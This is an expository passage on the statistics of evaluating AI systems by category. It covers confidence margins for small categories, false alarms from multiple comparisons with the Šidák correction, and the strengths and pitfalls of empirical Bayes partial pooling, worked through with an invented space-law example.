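Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, were more cautious about a change of similar size. They tested whether a language model graded answers better when its instructions included a sentence about the category. In the smallest category, with 159 questions, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, a difference of about three questions. They called this noise and published an interval for every category.

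A large difference between categories can be detectable even when one has few questions. GPQA Diamond, a harder selection from GPQA, has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning models scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. The margin of error on the gap between physics and chemistry is at most 15 points, so that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The margin for physics and biology could be as large as 25 points, so the evidence for that gap is much weaker.

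### Searching many categories for outliers

The more categories an evaluator examines, the more likely it is that one will stand out by chance. If a system were equally good at all 57 subjects of MMLU and the evaluator ran an independent test at the 5% level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁷ = 95%.

On average, about three subjects would appear unusual. Even with the six fields of the invented test, the chance of a false alarm would be 26%.

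Small categories are more likely to come first or last in a table sorted by accuracy. If the true accuracy were 74% in every field, the standard error would be about 5 points for the 80 contract law questions and 16 points for the eight space law questions. Space law would therefore often have the highest or lowest score, even though the system was no better or worse at it than at the other fields.

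One remedy is the Šidák correction, which makes each test stricter so that the chance of any false alarm across all the tests stays at 5%. For 57 tests, the significance level for each test is 1 − 0.95^(1/57), or about 0.09%. The intervals then extend 3.32 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the margin grows from 10 points to 17. Arawjo found that this correction worked well for comparing models on fewer than 100 items, and recommends it over more complicated bootstrap methods.

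The stricter standard also makes real failures easier to miss, so it is better to run fewer tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system depends on its retrieval base can sort the questions into covered and uncovered before looking at any scores, then make one comparison instead of 57. If an unexpected category then stands out, the evaluator can write new questions on it and test the system again. The original questions can't confirm the finding, because the category stood out on them partly by chance.

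### Borrowing information from other categories

When new questions are too expensive, an evaluator can use results from other categories to improve the estimate for a small one. This is called partial pooling. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a version called empirical Bayes. It combines the accuracy measured in a category with a prediction based on the others:

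1. Measure the accuracy *Z* in each category and estimate its squared standard error, *σ*² = *Z*(1 − *Z*)/*n*.
2. Split the data in half. On one half, train a regression model to predict accuracy from features such as the wording of the questions, the language model's confidence and which language model is answering.
3. Use the regression model to predict the accuracy *f* of each category in the other half.
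4. Estimate how far true accuracies typically lie from the predictions. To do this, average (*Z* − *f*)² − *σ*² over the categories, which removes the part of the error that comes from small samples. Call the result *A*, and set it to zero if it is negative.
5. Combine the two estimates for each category:

   estimate = [*σ*²/(*σ*² + *A*)]·*f* + [*A*/(*σ*² + *A*)]·*Z*.

6. Swap the two halves and repeat.

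The estimate stays close to the measured accuracy in a large category, where *σ*² is small, and moves towards the prediction as categories get smaller and *σ*² grows.

Fogliato and colleagues tested estimates that combine measured accuracy with a regression. They drew small samples from existing benchmarks 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full data. On average across the multiple-choice tests, the combined estimates had a squared error 30% lower than measured accuracy alone and 20% lower than the regression alone. The 95% intervals were also about 20% narrower, but on some tests they contained the true accuracy only slightly more than 90% of the time.

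The method's gains were largest in small categories. With ten questions in each category, its squared error was typically 19% lower than that of measured accuracy alone, and with 50 questions it was 14% lower. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most categories were large, the method did slightly worse than measured accuracy.

Partial pooling has a serious drawback for someone trying to find out whether a system generalises. Suppose *A* is 0.01, which means that true accuracies typically lie about 10 points from the predictions, and the regression predicts 75% for space law. The system answered two of eight questions correctly, so *σ*² is 0.25 × 0.75/8 = 0.0234. The estimate is then

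0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 25% = 60%.

The estimate makes a field in which the system did no better than guessing look almost normal. If the system had answered 20 of 80 questions correctly, the measured accuracy would still be 25%, but the estimate would be 34%, so the failure would still be obvious.

Pooling works because most small categories resemble the others. But a field missing from the retrieval base may differ from the others for that reason, and it may have few test questions because it is rare. Pooling can then reduce the average error while increasing the error in the most important category. In the experiments, estimates for categories with 15 or fewer questions mostly followed the regression. The regression's predictions differed between language models but varied little between tasks for the same model, so the estimates for small categories moved towards each model's usual score.

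Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when only some of the categories matter. The 95% guarantee for their intervals also applies only on average over all categories. The intervals could therefore miss the true accuracy in every field that the retrieval base doesn't cover and still meet the guarantee, as long as there were few such fields.

The formula for *σ*² can also give odd estimates in very small categories. If a model answered one of the eight space law questions correctly, the estimate would be 49%. If it answered none correctly, *σ*² would be zero, so the method would treat the score as exact and the estimate would drop to 0%. A variance estimate that never reaches zero would avoid this jump.

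Pooling covered and uncovered categories separately is safer, because success in contract law then can't raise the estimate for space law. This needs several uncovered categories, since two are too few to show how much such categories vary. Adding coverage to the regression's features could have a similar effect if the test includes enough uncovered categories to estimate the effect of coverage. In either case, the evaluator should publish the measured accuracy and the number of questions next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see that the model answered two of eight space law questions correctly when the pooled estimate was 60%.
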